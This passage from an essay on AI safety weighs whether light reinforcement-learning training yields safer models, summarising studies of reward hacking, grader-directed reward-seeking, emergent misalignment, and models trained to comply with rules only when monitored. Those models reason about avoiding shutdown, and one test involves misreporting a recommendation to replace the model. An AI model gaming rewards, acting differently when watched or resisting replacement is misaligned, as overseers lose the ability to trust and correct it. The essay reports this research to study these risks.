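The grader's supposed preference changed the earlier checkpoint's behaviour by 16 points and the late one's by 78. The researchers saw a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply paid more attention to the documents.

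This is good evidence for the premise, with some limits. The run had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The invented documents also made the earlier checkpoint more honest whichever version it read, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate. The model showed some reward-seeking before the late stage. On tests designed to reveal it, both checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. A shorter run would have produced a model that was less reward-seeking but probably still somewhat so.

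Reward-seeking is also different from scheming. The measure can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. Carlsmith is less worried about models that seek only reward on the current task, because they have less reason to fake good behaviour on an honest test or to help with a takeover long afterwards.

### Small changes with broad effects

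Other experiments suggest that what a model is rewarded for can matter more than how long it is trained. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can make a model misaligned well beyond the subject of the training. They called this emergent misalignment. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. Soligo, Turner and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2026 follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust.

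Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect when a model learns to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training environments as part of the evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse in unrelated situations. In their own tests, an open-weight OpenAI model that had learned to reward hack was also more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, which shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

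*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a more useful comparison for the light-training argument. Misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Models told during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, a method called inoculation prompting, scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked. If the number of updates mattered most, neither discovering a hack nor changing the wording of a prompt should have made so much difference.

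Light training could help by giving the model fewer chances to find a hack. If one rollout in 10,000 contains a usable hack, 1,000 rollouts have about a 10% chance of including one, and 100,000 are nearly certain to. But stopping early only works if the hack is rarer than the ability the developer wants, and fixing the checker would deal with the hack more directly.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) likewise attributes current misalignment mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, especially on tasks that are hard to grade. Its author doubts that these models have coherent hidden goals and is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives. A developer who accepts this diagnosis would try to improve grading before cutting the number of training steps.

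### Latent dispositions as well as latent abilities

If reinforcement learning can bring out a rare ability, it can presumably also bring out a rare bad disposition. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model that already had a weak tendency to follow company rules only when it believed someone was monitoring it. They rewarded the model for doing good work and following the rules. They trained it only under monitoring, so a model that always complied would have earned the same reward as one that complied only when watched.

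At most 20 steps of reinforcement learning were enough to amplify the model's tendency to comply more when monitored. On three tasks, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance was 1 to 18 percentage points before training and averaged between 43 and 95 afterwards. Before training, most of the model's compliance under monitoring came with reasoning about avoiding shutdown so it could keep helping people. Rewarding compliance strengthened both the compliance and that reasoning, much as random rewards strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing code.

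After the same training, models without the implanted traits showed none of the behaviour on two of the three tasks. On the third, the gap came from following the policy and not from reasoning about oversight. The researchers therefore attribute the behaviour to the traits and not to reinforcement learning alone. The effect also didn't extend to a separate test in which a model could misreport a recommendation to replace it, where reinforcement learning made misreporting less common.

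On two of the tasks, the gap peaked early in some runs and then shrank, so stopping at the peak would have left the model at its most deceptive. This result challenges the light-training argument most, because it shows that less training isn't always safer. The experiment ran for only 20 steps, so it can't show whether longer training would have removed the behaviour.

Carlsmith's report has a more general objection to light training, based on what he calls slack, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. A low-slack process resembles a firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, rather than one whose employees can take long lunches and follow their own interests. Developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

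Carlsmith isn't sure whether it is better for a model to have more or less slack, meaning room to depart from what the reward favours. He leans towards less, because it gives more confidence about what kind of model training will produce. He calls it wishful thinking to count on slack for alignment. A model with slack might depart in a good direction, but it might also end up with some other bad goal.

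The best reply is that a lightly trained model stays close to the base model rather than ending up with a random goal, and *Thinking about reasoning models* argues that the habits learned from human text are mostly benign. The case for light training therefore depends on the base model's habits, which depend on its data. In an experiment described in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models with 6.9 billion parameters were pretrained from scratch, with only the text about AI systems varied. The paper argues that text depicting misaligned AI can make the final models less aligned. Byrnes gives an older example, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says had no reinforcement learning and was badly misaligned in a very human way.

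Light training might also fail to remove an existing bad habit. *Thinking about reasoning models* predicts, with 75% confidence, that a model which started out scheming would keep scheming through about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero had. So light training preserves the base model's dispositions, good or bad. This is an advantage when those dispositions are better than the ones the reward would favour, and a developer would have to check each model to see whether they are.

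Heavy training could have a protective side effect. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* considers models that scheme during training because scheming earns more reward. It suggests that reinforcement learning may also select for a lasting belief that the model is still in training, so the model might keep behaving well after release. This is speculative, and a developer would be relying on the model not to realize it had been released.

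### Long tasks

Light training also looks less practical for long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with tools before anyone can judge the result. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* distinguishes making rare but reachable behaviour more common from what it calls barrier-crossing discovery, where ordinary sampling would hardly ever succeed. Reward then helps only when combined with search, interaction or new information that exposes successes. A short run on such a task could end before the model received any reward.

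A defender can answer that a long task may need only small improvements to familiar steps, as the experiments on composition suggest. Raising the success rate of one step from 60% to 95% requires a divergence of at least 0.33 nats. Over 50 independent steps the total is about 17 nats, even though the model may have learned only one general habit, such as checking its work. A large divergence on long tasks is therefore weak evidence of a large change in the model's aims.

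Even if training is light, the length of the tasks may matter. Carlsmith expects developers to want models that plan over long periods, and thinks that training for this makes goals that extend beyond the current task more likely. He suggests using shorter tasks, which would reduce that risk but also give models less of the practice they need for long ones. A developer who needs an agent that can work for days may therefore have to choose between capability and caution, a choice that light training was supposed to make unnecessary.

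What AI companies currently spend on RLVR also counts against the idea that the rest of a long run is nearly worthless. Byrnes has no reliable figure, but he cites a guess that RLVR takes about 20% of the computing power used for training. Companies would not pay for that much RLVR if a small fraction of it brought most of the benefit. Byrnes's explanation is that the abilities RLVR improves are valuable, even if the model changes little.

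### Distilling from a heavily trained teacher

Developers can avoid long reinforcement learning on a model by distilling a stronger model into it. The distilled model has formally had no reinforcement learning, though its teacher may have had a great deal. Byrnes says that training on reasoning written by another company's RLVR model should count as reinforcement learning. He also points out that distillation can't advance the state of the art, because somebody has to train the teacher first.

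Whether the teacher's goals carry over depends partly on what its answers reveal. Short, correct mathematics solutions may show little about how the teacher behaves when nobody is watching. But *Thinking about reasoning models*, though optimistic about reinforcement learning, accepts that a few megabytes of supervised examples would be enough to turn a model into a human-like schemer. It estimates that distilling a reasoning model's abilities into a base model takes about the same amount of text.

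Developers could remove transcripts in which the teacher reasons about its grader, but a filter can only catch what the teacher writes down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. It isn't clear whether a student would pick up a tendency that leaves no obvious trace in the text.

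Removing harmful examples may not be enough either. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, models can generalise from a combination of examples that each look harmless to a much broader character. Evans also warns that common remedies, such as diluting bad data with good or adding corrective fine-tuning, may hide misalignment instead of removing it. A developer who distils to avoid the effects of heavy reinforcement learning would therefore need to test the student's behaviour as carefully as the teacher's, including in situations the transcripts don't cover.
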